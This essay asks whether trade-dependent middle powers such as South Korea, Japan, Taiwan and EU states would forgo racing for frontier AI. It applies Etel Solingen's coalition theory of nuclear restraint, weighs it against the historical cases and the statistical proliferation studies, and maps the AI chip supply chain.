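# Would Economically Integrated States Forgo the Race for Frontier AI?

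## Why might a country that lives by trade give up the bomb?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. American companies lead that work, and Chinese companies are some months behind. South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the members of the European Union are middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China that have real economic or diplomatic weight. They are also economically integrated states, meaning their income depends heavily on trade, foreign investment and cross-border supply chains. Several of them make components or machines that the leading AI developers cannot easily get elsewhere. An international attempt to limit frontier AI would probably need these states' cooperation, but whether they would give it is an open question.

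The political scientist Etel Solingen argued in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994) that governments whose hold on power rested on trade, foreign investment and growth tended to give up nuclear weapons, because pursuing the bomb endangered all three. If this reasoning carries over to AI, trade-dependent governments should be fairly easy to recruit to an agreement on limits. But an AI industry, unlike a bomb, can itself bring in growth and investment, so these governments might join the race for the same reason.

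### The treaty in the background

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency to check that it isn't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. In exchange, these members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states commit in Article VI to negotiate towards disarmament.

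The number of nuclear-armed states has stayed small. According to Stanford University Press' *Introduction Excerpt for The Nuclear Club*, the unofficial nuclear club has grown by only four members on net since 1968, and four countries gave up arsenals in the same period: South Africa, Kazakhstan, Belarus and Ukraine. The last three had inherited Soviet weapons at independence. Many more states had the industry and the enemies to consider building a bomb, and the puzzle is why so few built one.

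### What fear leaves unexplained

The usual explanation for why some states build the bomb is fear. According to neorealism, a school of international relations theory, states have no authority above them and must secure their own survival, so they try to match their rivals' power. Nuclear weapons are one way to do that.

Solingen accepted that fear matters but argued that it explains too little. The security concerns of countries like South Korea, Taiwan and Israel had been roughly constant for thirty years, while some of these countries' nuclear policies had shifted. Knowing that a government is afraid also doesn't tell you what it will do. It can test a weapon openly, leave its rivals unsure whether it has one, rely on an ally's arsenal, or renounce nuclear weapons in the hope of avoiding escalation or getting the other side to do the same.

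In a set of lecture slides, Solingen made a related objection, that the security explanation conflates the security of the state with that of the regime that runs it. A bomb might protect the state by deterring a neighbour but weaken the regime, if the government loses the foreign loans on which its popularity depends.

Solingen found that democracy, another possible explanation, fit the evidence poorly. Democracies rarely fight one another, so one might expect them to be more willing to disarm together. But military dictatorships in Brazil and Argentina began cooperating on nuclear matters in 1980, while elected governments in India and Pakistan failed to agree on mutual denuclearization. She proposed looking instead at economic strategies and the groups that gain from each.

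### Two ways of staying in power

The theory's central unit is the ruling coalition, the set of interests a government needs on its side to stay in office. Solingen describes two types and says both are simplifications.

An internationalizing coalition seeks power through growth and access to the world economy. (In 1994 she called it a "liberalizing" coalition, but "internationalizing" is more accurate because the state often manages the opening closely and need not relax its political control, at least at first.) Its core members are export firms, holders of highly mobile assets, banks and industrial groups large enough to survive without state protection, and the public agencies that manage money. It can also include smaller firms that export or supply exporters, their skilled workers, and managers, scientists, engineers and other professionals whose work draws on open international exchange.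 Big business has particular influence in the coalition because it can move its capital abroad.

This kind of government stays in power by delivering growth, which depends on foreign customers to buy the country's exports and foreign lenders and investors to finance its factories. A suspected weapons programme threatens both trade and finance, because other states may impose sanctions and investors may decide the country is too risky. Restraint can bring debt relief, export markets, technology transfer, food imports, aid and investment, which the government can use to widen its support at home.

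An inward-looking coalition relies on self-sufficiency, state industry, protected markets and nationalism. It draws in firms that compete with imports and have close ties to the state, small businesses, unskilled workers, state employees, and politicians who would lose patronage if state enterprises shrank. Armed forces that buy their weapons abroad may join, since economic adjustment programmes tend to cut their budgets. Solingen adds that such coalitions in the Middle East and South Asia often attract radical religious movements, which draw support from resentment of economic reforms that people see as imposed from outside.

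Its leaders hold these groups together partly with jobs and subsidies and partly with what the political scientist Jack Snyder calls mythmaking, which means selling stories that justify spending public money on the coalition's members. A nuclear programme suits both purposes because it employs a large state establishment and symbolises national independence in a way no consumer good can match. Sanctions are also a weaker threat to a government that has already turned away from foreign markets and lenders, because it has less to lose. North Korea comes closest to the pure type. Its doctrine of self-reliance, *juche*, was central to the regime's claim to rule, and nuclear weapons served as proof of technical achievement when the South's economy was visibly pulling ahead.

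Solingen developed the argument at book length in *Nuclear Logics* (2007), which compares nine countries in East Asia and the Middle East. According to the publisher, Princeton University Press, leaders in places like South Korea, Taiwan and Japan had stronger incentives to avoid the costs of nuclear weapons, while leaders in most of the Middle Eastern cases had stronger incentives to exploit the weapons in nationalist platforms. In *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Solingen explains that these costs are economic, political and reputational, and include opportunity costs, the things a country could have done with the same money and goodwill. Inward-looking leaders face these costs too, but fewer of them.

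### How a nuclear programme becomes an exporter's problem

Solingen's first assumption is that a group's ties to the world economy shape what it wants, including which trade-offs it will accept. This explains how exporters, most of whom have no opinion about uranium enrichment, might come to have one.

Since the 1970s, governments that kept their nuclear intentions ambiguous, for example by refusing inspection of all their facilities or by cheating on NPT commitments, have lost some access to markets, capital and technology. The United States first imposed such penalties alone, through the Symington amendment of 1976 and a non-proliferation act that soon followed. Joint arrangements came next, notably the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting states coordinate what they will sell. Solingen gives the example of a group of firms that wants to import highly sophisticated computers. The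 firms have no reason to care about their country's refusal to renounce nuclear weapons until it puts the supply of computers in doubt. The firms also learn to anticipate penalties that nobody has yet imposed.

So the exporters' interest in restraint depends on someone creating a link between the weapons programme and the computers, and keeping it credible.

The second assumption is that nuclear choices, besides responding to foreign pressure, strengthen some domestic groups and weaken others. An ambiguous programme tends to be large, expensive and hard for outsiders to audit. Solingen cites an estimate that a weapons programme would have absorbed three-quarters of the outlay of India's proposed Fourth Five-Year Plan. Ending the ambiguity opens budgets to scrutiny and shrinks the bureaucracies that depended on them. That helps finance ministries, central banks and private firms, which belong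 to the internationalizing coalition. Governments in Argentina and Brazil had put billions of dollars into nuclear projects in the 1970s, and those projects were among the main casualties when the state contracted over the following two decades. Argentina's programme, which the navy had controlled for more than 35 years, ended up under a planning director whose main goal was to privatise it.

Together these assumptions imply that internationalizing coalitions, in Solingen's words, "perceive little inherent benefit" in nuclear ambiguity, for domestic as well as international reasons. The AI comparison depends mostly on this claim. Solingen rejects the idea that these governments wanted a bomb and gave up the right to one in return for access to markets. In her account, outside rewards add to a preference that they already hold. Her example is the $10 billion in loan guarantees that the United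 States approved for Israel's Labor government in the early 1990s, after the government had taken a more flexible line in peace talks. She calls the guarantees a windfall for a policy that Labor supported anyway.

If a governing coalition accepts restraint only in return for payment, the restraint lasts as long as the payments do, and the price rises with the value of what is given up. If the coalition wants restraint for its own reasons, it should survive a lapse in payments and cost outsiders relatively little.

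These explanations are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, because governments that dropped their nuclear programmes usually got something in return. Solingen points out that American and Soviet pressure against the spread of nuclear weapons was constant for most of the Cold War, and that governments responded to it very differently depending on who ruled. This is good evidence that domestic politics matters, but weaker evidence against the view that governments traded their programmes away, since a government that depends on exports has more to lose from sanctions and might accept less in return. The better evidence for her reading is that domestic reformers targeted nuclear budgets they wanted to cut anyway.

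### Where the argument applies

Solingen restricted her claim in several ways, and the restrictions matter more than usual when someone borrows the theory for a different technology.

The theory covers only what she calls "fence-sitters", second-tier states that could pursue nuclear weapons but have not committed themselves either way. The term describes a state's political position, so a fence-sitter may have quite advanced capabilities. The theory does not cover the great powers. She writes that competition over security explains the decisions of the original five nuclear states almost by itself. They made those decisions before the world economy was as integrated as it later became, and before there was a treaty to break. By analogy, the theory gives no reason to expect restraint from the United States or China on frontier AI, and their racing is not evidence against it.

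It also assumes a particular international setting. In *Author's Response*, Solingen explains that she studies only the years since the non-proliferation regime began, so that every government she compares faced the same institutions and those institutions can't account for the differences. Few of her nine cases, she says, strongly supported the idea that the regime was the main reason for giving up nuclear weapons, and a government may well have decided to abstain before it signed the treaty. But throughout the period, other countries expected fence-sitters to respect the regime, and fence-sitters expected a share in the benefits of the world economy in return. Her cases can't show what exporters in those countries would have wanted without such expectations.

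Solingen calls her claim "a pattern, not an infallible rule", and gives China as an example of how it can fail. Domestic coalitions there strongly supported integration with the world economy while resisting international regimes on security, human rights and the environment. She thought in 1994 that other countries were losing patience with this selectiveness, and that commitment to international regimes was becoming all or nothing. China went on to become the world's largest exporter of goods without giving up much of that resistance, so the forecast was at best premature. A large enough economy can apparently trade on its own terms. South Korea and Taiwan are much smaller, and the European Union is an awkward case in between.

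Real governments also mix the two types. Sometimes the two camps are so evenly matched that neither can impose a clear strategy, which is how Solingen reads much of Argentina's postwar history. Weak internationalizers find it harder than strong ones to curb a nuclear programme, partly because opponents can accuse them of selling out to foreigners. They have to deliver growth and maintain good foreign ties without appearing to take orders from abroad.

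In Solingen's account, cooperation depends on whether the particular groups that keep the government in power earn their living from the world economy. The countries in a region don't need to trade much with one another, and the gains from trade don't need to reach the whole population. A high ratio of exports to national income is therefore only a rough sign that the theory applies. A country could export a great deal and still have a government whose voters and donors have little stake in the world economy.

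### When internationalizers might build the bomb after all

The closing chapter of *Nuclear Logics* sketches four futures, only two of which would support the theory. In her reply to reviewers, Solingen names three developments that could lead to new nuclear states even where internationalizers had been in charge. Leaders might appeal to nationalism for short-term advantage, miscalculate and go too far. They might lose power to protectionist coalitions that favor nuclear weapons more. Or a global recession might ruin the growth on which their whole position depends. She had written about these possibilities in 2006, and observed that they had become especially relevant by 2008, with the financial crisis under way.

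If protectionists replaced internationalizers in government and then started a weapons programme, that would fit the theory well. A government that built the bomb while still committed to open markets would be much harder to reconcile with it. The recession case falls somewhere between, because a collapse in world trade removes the reward for restraint even though nobody's goals have changed.

### The same argument about AI

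In the case of AI, racing means trying to reach or stay at the frontier of capability ahead of others. Restraint means that a state that could build, buy into or supply frontier AI development chooses not to, or does so only within agreed limits. Most countries lack the means to train frontier models, just as most lacked the means to start a nuclear weapons programme, so the fact that they haven't done so isn't evidence of whether trade leads states to hold back.

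Applied to AI, the claim would be that a government that depends on an internationalizing coalition will accept limits on frontier AI if racing would endanger its markets, capital or supply of technology and would offer the coalition little direct benefit. Both conditions held reasonably often in the nuclear case, but neither is obvious for AI. No treaty limits frontier AI in the way that the NPT limits nuclear weapons, so a middle power that raced would break no settled norm and face no standing penalty. The promise of growth from AI could also appeal to the same exporters, banks and engineers who saw no benefit to themselves in a bomb.

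The comparison is also unsettled on the domestic side. The closest equivalent to a national nuclear programme is probably the pursuit of sovereign AI, meaning models or infrastructure that a state can keep running without a foreign government's permission. It has some of the same nationalist appeal and state funding. But export firms worried about losing access to foreign models might also support it, and the nuclear theory does not predict an alliance between exporters and nationalists.

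### Who makes what

Many countries help produce compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. What the middle powers could withhold depends on their role in that production.

| Step | Leading firms | Home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google | United States |
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML, with optics from Zeiss | Netherlands, Germany |
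| Other chip-making equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan |
| Silicon wafers and light-sensitive coatings | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Japan |
| Manufacturing advanced chips | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |
| Training frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | United States |

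Typically, an American company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip but owns no factory to make it. TSMC manufactures the processor in Taiwan on wafers that often come from Japan, using Dutch machines that print the finest features with extreme ultraviolet light. Memory from South Korea is then packaged with the processor, and the finished product most often goes to an American data centre. China is building its own supply chain with less advanced equipment.

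Some of these steps are chokepoints, controlled by so few firms or states that those few can stop everyone else. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet machines, and TSMC makes more of the most advanced AI chips than any other manufacturer. This gives several middle powers leverage that states undecided about nuclear weapons mostly lacked. South Korea, for example, bought nuclear technology in the 1970s from suppliers that could threaten to cut it off, but in AI it is a supplier as well as a customer.

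### Three things that restraint could mean

For states in this position, "holding back on AI" could mean three different choices, and a government might easily make one and refuse the others.

The mildest way to forgo the race is not to build frontier models. The government leaves the most expensive training runs to foreign companies and neither funds nor encourages a domestic attempt. Its firms can still use AI as much as they like, just as a country can run nuclear power stations without having a bomb. This form is also the hardest to recognise from outside, because a government that holds back on purpose looks much like one that is short of money or slow to organise.

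**Accepting a cap** means that the government agrees to stay below some limit, such as on the compute used in a single training run, and lets others check that it does. This is closest to what NPT members without weapons agreed to. A country can accept a cap and still keep an active AI industry. How much it gives up depends on how near its developers are to the limit and whether foreign competitors are under the same one. A country whose best models are far behind the frontier might give up almost nothing for years.

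A government can **withhold inputs** by stopping its companies from selling chips, memory or machines to developers who exceed a limit, wherever those developers are. The nuclear parallel is the Nuclear Suppliers Group. For Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, this form of restraint has the most effect on the rest of the world. In Solingen's account, exporters favour restraint because a weapons programme threatens their sales. But withholding chips or memory means giving up sales, so exporters have good reason to fight it unless a bigger customer or an ally would punish them for selling. If South Korea left the largest training runs to American companies, for example, that would be poor evidence that it would stop selling them memory.

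## Does the nuclear record bear this explanation out?

South Korea, Taiwan and Japan ought to be the best cases for Solingen's theory. Each had hostile neighbours, engineers able to attempt a bomb, and a government whose economic strategy depended on exports. None has nuclear weapons today. But all three also depended on the United States for their defence, and for most of the period Washington didn't want them to have the bomb. So the same record fits a simpler explanation, that they stopped because the United States told them to.

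### South Korea

Park Chung-hee, who ruled South Korea from 1961 until his death in 1979, started a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, around the time the United States withdrew one of its two infantry divisions from the country. His government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. Such a plant separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can be used in new fuel or in a bomb.

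South Korea was also buying its first nuclear power stations, which gave foreign suppliers something to withhold. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the United States and Canada trusted their customers much less. The political scientist Nicholas Miller writes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that Washington threatened to cut off nuclear supplies, and Canada threatened to block the purchase of power reactors, unless Seoul gave up the reprocessing plant. American threats to end military protection and foreign aid also played a key role.

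Park had a lot to lose because, as Solingen explains, his rule rested on growth and political stability. The power stations mattered to both, since the 1973 oil crisis had made imported energy very expensive. Miller quotes Solingen's judgement that the economy might have stalled without American equipment and fuel for the first plant.

South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and dropped the French plant early in 1976, and Miller dates the end of the weapons programme to the late 1970s. Park had turned the economy towards exports in 1964, so the programme began under the kind of government that, according to the theory, should have seen little use for one. The growth strategy didn't prevent Park from starting the programme, though it might explain why he gave in.

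### Taiwan

Taiwan's Kuomintang government faced a standing threat of invasion from China, which tested its first bomb in 1964. Taiwan responded by building facilities that could have supported a weapon. Joseph Yager, an analyst whom Solingen cites, thought Taiwan wanted the option of a bomb, not necessarily the bomb itself. In *Importing the Bomb*, Matthew Kroenig (2009) lists Taiwan as having received help with plutonium reprocessing from France, starting in 1975.

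American pressure again worked partly through Taiwan's need for electricity. Taiwan imported over 80 per cent of its energy, mostly as oil, and planned to replace much of it with nuclear power using American fuel. Miller cites an account of a 1977 meeting at which most of the Taiwanese officials present said that Taiwan had to accept Washington's demands, because reactors would soon supply half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

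This is unusually direct evidence of what officials were thinking, and it fits both explanations. The officials were worried about the economy, as Solingen would expect, but a foreign government's threat had caused that worry.

Solingen adds that the Kuomintang needed foreign investment and export earnings for political reasons too. Taiwan was losing diplomatic recognition, and large foreign reserves were one way to make up for its isolation. A nuclear crisis would have put those reserves at risk as well.

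According to Miller, Taiwan and South Korea gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. But Taiwan resumed secret work in the 1980s. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute, defected to the United States with evidence of it, and Washington made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor. By then Taiwan was one of the most trade-dependent economies in the world.

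Taiwan's second attempt counts somewhat against Solingen's explanation. The United States had broken off formal relations with Taiwan in 1979 and ended their defence treaty. Solingen argues that this weakens the alliance explanation, because the commitment that supposedly kept Taiwan from building a bomb had become doubtful. But if Taiwan went back to reprocessing once the commitment was in doubt, it did roughly what the alliance explanation predicts. In Solingen's favour, the work seems to have stayed small, and the government gave way quickly when the Americans confronted it.

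### Japan

Japan never had a weapons programme to stop. Between 1968 and 1970, scholars working secretly for Prime Minister Sato Eisaku's government studied whether the country should build a bomb and advised against it. Japan signed the NPT in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976. Meanwhile, it acquired the means to separate plutonium, with French help that Kroenig dates from 1971, so it has long had the technical basis for a weapon.

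Japan's postwar growth strategy, the Yoshida Doctrine, was to concentrate on trade and leave most of its defence to the United States. The alliance included protection by American nuclear weapons. Solingen treats this protection as part of the strategy because it spared the government the cost of a large military and gave opponents of a Japanese bomb a good argument at home.

American opposition was weakest in Japan's case. Japan made its main nuclear decisions in the 1970s, when its alliance with the United States was at its lowest point. President Nixon and other American officials signalled that they would tolerate a Japanese bomb and perhaps welcome one, but Japan still didn't build one. So coercion can't be the main explanation, and American protection looks like a less convincing one than usual, since Japanese leaders had reasons to doubt that protection.

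Japan had several other reasons to abstain. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, much of the public firmly opposed nuclear weapons, and the government faced institutional constraints. Solingen concludes that all these causes together made the outcome virtually inevitable, so no single cause explains Japan's abstention.

Japan also had commercial reasons to abstain. Miller draws on research by Jacques Hymans and Llewelyn Hughes, who found that Japan's nuclear power industry had become a powerful opponent of any weapons effort, partly because it feared losing uranium imports. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, industry officials objected even to discussing the nuclear option, because it might disrupt their plans to reprocess fuel. These companies resemble the exporters in Solingen's theory, though they wanted to protect trade in nuclear materials in particular.

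### Did the alliance do the work?

According to the rival explanation, an ally's protection reduces a state's need for a bomb, and the ally's threat to withdraw that protection gives the state a reason not to build one. South Korea and Taiwan could not easily replace the United States as a protector, so they would have had to heed its threats whether or not they exported anything. Chicago Policy Review's *Advancing the Study of Nuclear (Non)proliferation* argues more broadly that the wave of research that includes *Nuclear Logics* neglected basic security concerns.

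Solingen answers that superpower protection has been neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. Superpower guarantees played no part in the decisions of Egypt, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa to reverse course. North Korea, Iraq, Pakistan and Israel all had superpower commitments of some kind, and none of them effectively gave up its programme as a result. North Korea's protectors had even fought a war on its behalf, yet it began working towards a weapon long before the Soviet collapse gave it strong reasons to fear abandonment.

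Solingen's reply on coercion is that American pressure succeeded where leaders depended on the world economy and failed where they didn't. Yager had asked why the Taiwanese authorities yielded "so readily" to American demands when other governments resisted. Solingen thinks only domestic politics can answer this. In her account, the Kuomintang gave way because its whole programme of growth, investment and export markets depended on good relations abroad.

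This is a reasonable argument, but some of the failures have other explanations. Miller recounts that the United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when other geopolitical aims took priority. The sanctions on South Africa were also a response to apartheid, so its leaders believed that ending the weapons programme would not get them lifted. In these cases American pressure was not sustained or offered no relief in return for disarming, and it might have failed against an export-led government too.

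Solingen also argues that the growth strategies led to the alliances. She writes that Park chose alliance over self-reliance because of how he intended to stay in power. This fits Japan well, but South Korea signed its defence treaty with the United States in 1953 and Taiwan in 1954, years before either government committed to export-led growth. In these two cases, the strategy explains at most why they stayed in the alliance and tried so hard to maintain it.

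Argentina and Brazil are useful cases because neither had a superpower guarantee or was offered protection in return for accepting nuclear inspections. Both kept sensitive nuclear work outside full international inspection for many years, then accepted inspections in the early 1990s under presidents who were opening their economies. In 1991 they also set up a joint agency to check each other's nuclear materials.

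However, neither Brazil nor Argentina had much need of protection. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) opens with a remark by Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, that building a bomb would be "stupid" because Brazil had no threats. Miller notes that scholars also disagree about whether Argentina ever wanted a weapon. The two cases therefore show that a government can give up nuclear ambitions without a guarantee, but they provide little evidence about whether a frightened government would do so for the sake of trade.

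### What evidence could separate the two explanations?

The ideal test of Solingen's theory would be a government that depended on trade, faced a serious enemy and could build a bomb, but had no ally to protect it and no supplier threatening it. If several such governments had forgone nuclear weapons, that would be strong evidence for her theory, but if most had built them, that would count heavily against it. The opposite case, a closed economy under heavy and sustained American pressure, would also help, because alliance coercion should work there if security is the deciding factor.

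Few countries come close to the first description. Solingen lists Vietnam, Singapore, Chile, Egypt and Jordan among the many states that faced external conflict without security guarantees and did not resort to nuclear weapons. These cases are good evidence against the view that fear alone leads states to build bombs, but weaker evidence for the trade theory. Singapore and Jordan had little of the industry that a weapons programme needs. Vietnam had a closed, centrally planned economy until the late 1980s, so its abstention needs some other explanation.

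Timing within each country could also help show whether economic officials and exporters formed their own preference against nuclear weapons or acquired it from foreign threats. The preference was their own if finance ministers and exporters argued against a weapons programme before any foreign government had made a threat. Taiwan's 1977 meeting counts against Solingen's explanation on this test, since the officials were responding to American demands. In Japan the objections came earlier and with less prompting, but they are hard to separate from public revulsion at nuclear weapons. Better evidence would probably have to come from the archives of economic ministries and business associations.

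The three East Asian cases can't settle the question because the proposed causes occur together in all of them. Each government wanted export-led growth, each had an American alliance, and each bought nuclear technology from suppliers that opposed proliferation. Solingen concedes that these are easy cases for alliance arguments, meaning cases where such arguments are most likely to look right. They are about as easy for her own theory.

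The American threats also worked partly by putting growth at risk. When Washington threatened Taiwan's supply of reactor fuel, it used a security relationship to create an economic cost. Coercion and economic dependence each needed the other, so it may not make much sense to try to separate their effects in such cases. But the two theories differ about a government that nobody is threatening. Solingen's theory implies that an export-led government would hold back anyway, while the coercion theory gives no reason to expect restraint.

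### What happens when researchers count countries?

Statistical studies compare many countries over many years, so they don't rely on three similar cases. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) built a data set that separates three stages on the way to a bomb: exploring the idea, pursuing a weapon through steps such as a cabinet decision or dedicated technology, and acquiring one. They used hazard models, which estimate how a factor changes the chance that a country will reach a stage in a given year if it hasn't already. They also used a related method that compares the stages directly.

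Their results give some support to both explanations. Proliferation was strongly associated with low integration in the world economy, as Solingen would predict. It was also associated with external threats and the lack of a great-power guarantee, as the alliance explanation would predict, and with the level of economic development.

Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke took a similar approach in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007). Their codebook for the study (2006) divides proliferation into two stages, having a weapons production programme and possessing the weapons. Their work bears on trade only indirectly. According to Kroenig's summary, they found that states with greater industrial capacity or more threatening surroundings were more likely to proliferate. If capacity matters, some trading states may have abstained because they could not build a bomb.

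Kroenig's own study is the most direct challenge to Solingen. He examined 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 to find what made them more likely to acquire a bomb. He was mainly interested in sensitive nuclear assistance, meaning help with weapon designs, bomb-grade material, or plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. But he also tested the trade theory, using two measures. "Openness" is a country's exports plus imports divided by its national income, and "liberalization" is the change in that ratio over three, five or ten years.

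Openness had no statistically significant effect in either model that included it, and liberalization had none across all countries. Among the 18 countries with weapons programmes, liberalization had a significant effect, but contrary to Solingen's argument, countries whose trade was growing relative to income were more likely to get the bomb. Kroenig concluded that a country's relationship to the world economy does not appear to affect its chance of acquiring nuclear weapons. The evidence was somewhat stronger for alliance with a nuclear power, which was associated with a lower risk in two of three models, though only at a lenient threshold of significance.

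This null result is weaker evidence against Solingen than it sounds. Kroenig's estimate for openness points in the direction Solingen expects. Taken at face value, it implies that a country with a trade ratio 30 percentage points higher than another's would have about half the risk of acquiring a bomb. But the true effect could plausibly be anything from a cut in risk of about 80 per cent to an increase of about 50 per cent. The full model estimates the effects of nine factors from only nine countries that acquired weapons, which makes it hard to learn much about any one factor.

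Five of those nine countries were the original nuclear powers, which Solingen explicitly left out of her theory. The other four were Israel, India, South Africa and Pakistan. Kroenig also studied which countries got the bomb, whereas Solingen's theory is mainly about which ones try to get it, and a government can try and fail for technical reasons. For both reasons, his study is a rather indirect test of her claim. Singh and Way's is more direct because it covers the earlier stages.

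Kroenig's result may also understate the importance of trade. Countries that received sensitive assistance had an average trade ratio of about 39 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for others. If inward-looking governments are more inclined to seek such assistance, then it is part of how their politics leads to a bomb, and a model that holds assistance constant would hide some of that effect. The data can't show whether this happened.

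Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, object to the trade measure. South Korea's trade ratio was very low when Park adopted his export strategy in 1964, so a statistical model would have classed the country as a closed economy just as what Solingen calls an internationalizing coalition took charge. A rising ratio can also strengthen groups that trade has hurt, so high trade and a government committed to trade don't always go together. Large countries also tend to trade less relative to their income because they can buy more at home. Some of the apparent effect of openness in these studies may therefore be an effect of size.

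The objection is fair, but if trade figures can't identify an internationalizing coalition, researchers have to identify it by studying the country's politics, and they usually already know whether the country built a bomb. Solingen criticises neorealists for deciding that a threat was acute only after a government has tested a weapon. Her own theory is open to a similar criticism unless researchers classify the coalitions before looking at the nuclear outcomes.

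### Can any of these models predict?

In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), the political scientist Mark Bell gave the whole body of statistical work a harder test. By then, researchers had reported more than thirty factors that seemed to predict proliferation, more than the number of countries that have ever pursued a bomb. Solingen and Malnight describe his method.

Bell first checked whether each factor kept its apparent effect when he changed the other factors in the model. A finding that appears with only one set of controls is probably an accident of that set. He then used cross-validation, fitting a model to part of the data and testing how well it predicted the rest, because a model can closely fit the cases it was built on and still fail to predict others. Finally, he used random forests, a machine-learning method that divides the data in many ways and can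 detect complicated relationships that ordinary models miss.

Most of the factors failed to explain proliferation robustly, and none consistently explained or predicted it. Predictions for cases outside the sample were poor, and the published models did little better than an extremely simple one. Bell did not conclude that the factors are irrelevant, since weak correlations in thin data can't rule out a real cause. Models may also miss indirect causes or measure the relevant factors badly.

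Solingen and Malnight largely agree with this criticism, but point out that the political strength of internationalizing coalitions was not among the 31 factors Bell examined. Bell therefore neither tested nor refuted the coalition theory, but nobody has shown that coalition type would predict better than the factors he examined.

Forecasters have run into the same difficulty. PNNL, a laboratory of the US Department of Energy, built a model of how likely countries are to seek the bomb. It tested the model by "back-casting", or predicting a past year from that year's data, and compared the results with Singh and Way's categories. According to the report on the model, the model is not perfectly calibrated.

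The relationship between trade and nuclear decisions is too unstable to predict even nuclear decisions that researchers left out of the data, so it should not be used to predict a country's AI policy from its trade ratio. Decisions about AI differ much more from the original cases. If anything carries over to AI, it is the explanation of how trade affects government decisions, and each step of that explanation needs to be checked again.

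### What nuclear power stations add

In a study of civilian nuclear energy, Miller argues that its political effects roughly cancel its technical effects on the spread of nuclear weapons. The usual worry was that civilian programmes would spread the bomb because they train nuclear engineers, produce plutonium, can create a bureaucracy that wants a weapon, and give a government an innocent reason to buy sensitive equipment. Miller argues that they also make a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more painful.

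He compared countries with a power reactor in operation or under construction to countries without one.

| Measure | With a nuclear energy programme | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Countries pursuing a bomb that acquired one, since 1954 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
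| Years of pursuing a bomb in which the US had sanctions in place, 1945–2000 | 29% | 8.9% |

The seemingly large difference in the first row comes from only about four programmes in one group and eleven in the other. Once Miller accounted for wealth and industrial capacity, having an energy programme raised the odds of seeking a weapon by only about 40 per cent, an effect he could not distinguish from zero. Countries with reactors already running had a slightly lower annual chance of starting a weapons programme than other countries. He admits that rare events limit what such tests can detect, but they should still have detected a link as strong as many people feared, and they did not.

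How sanctions hurt is most relevant to Solingen's theory. Most reactors use low-enriched uranium fuel, and in 2017, 31 countries operated nuclear power programmes but only 12 made the fuel rods. A few American, Chinese, French, Russian and South Korean firms designed and built most of the reactors. A country could enrich its own fuel, but that would attract the suspicion it wanted to avoid. From 1978 the United States sold nuclear equipment only to countries that accepted inspections at all their nuclear sites, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992.

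Sweden got caught in this way with little confrontation. Its government started a nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a weapon, and planned to get plutonium as a by-product of making electricity. But its reactors needed heavy water from the United States, and military use would have violated the spirit of the cooperation agreement. By 1963 Swedish officials had worked out that it would be cheaper to run reactors on enriched American uranium, which came with inspections. The United States had kept the price low to encourage this choice. Sweden gradually became dependent on a supplier that opposed its weapons plans, which was one of several reasons it gave them up.

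This resembles Solingen's account of firms that need foreign computers, but the dependence is more specific. Countries with nuclear energy programmes had significantly lower trade openness than others, and Miller finds little sign that they were more vulnerable to outside pressure except through nuclear trade. So how easily a country can be stopped may depend less on how much it trades overall than on whether it relies on an input that a few suppliers control and are willing to withhold.

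Restraint failed when that threat was missing or too weak. France built its bomb before the United States had a strong policy against proliferation, and faced no sanctions for it. India and Pakistan had energy programmes too, but Washington waived its penalties. By 2017 American firms had won only four of the 60 reactor projects then under construction worldwide, so the United States had less to withhold than in the 1970s. Miller thinks Washington could apply other pressure, such as restricting access to finance, but doesn't claim this would necessarily work as well.

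His evidence shares some weaknesses with Solingen's. He describes Japan, Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea as easy cases for his argument, because all four were friendly to the United States and therefore likely to respond to it. Some countries also stopped short of a weapon while keeping much of the ability to build one. By one count, 21 countries have developed enrichment or reprocessing plants without acquiring nuclear weapons, and some of them did so to keep the option of a weapon without facing the consequences of building one.

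### How far to trust the nuclear claim

The best-supported part of the claim is that economic dependence makes a government easier to dissuade. South Korea and Taiwan both gave way when suppliers threatened to withhold something their growth plans needed, and Taiwanese officials privately said so. The Swedish case and Miller's wider comparisons also support this. It would be surprising if this were wrong, although nobody can say how much the economic threats would have achieved without the military alliance behind them.

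Solingen's stronger claim, that export-led governments see little benefit in a bomb even when nobody is pressing them, deserves less confidence. Japan in the 1970s is good evidence for it, and Argentina and Brazil offer some support. But Park started a weapons programme after he had committed South Korea to exports, and Taiwan resumed secret work when it was trading more than ever. The statistical studies disagree about trade, and the measure they use is a poor guide to who is in power. The stronger claim seems plausible for some countries but unproven as a general rule.

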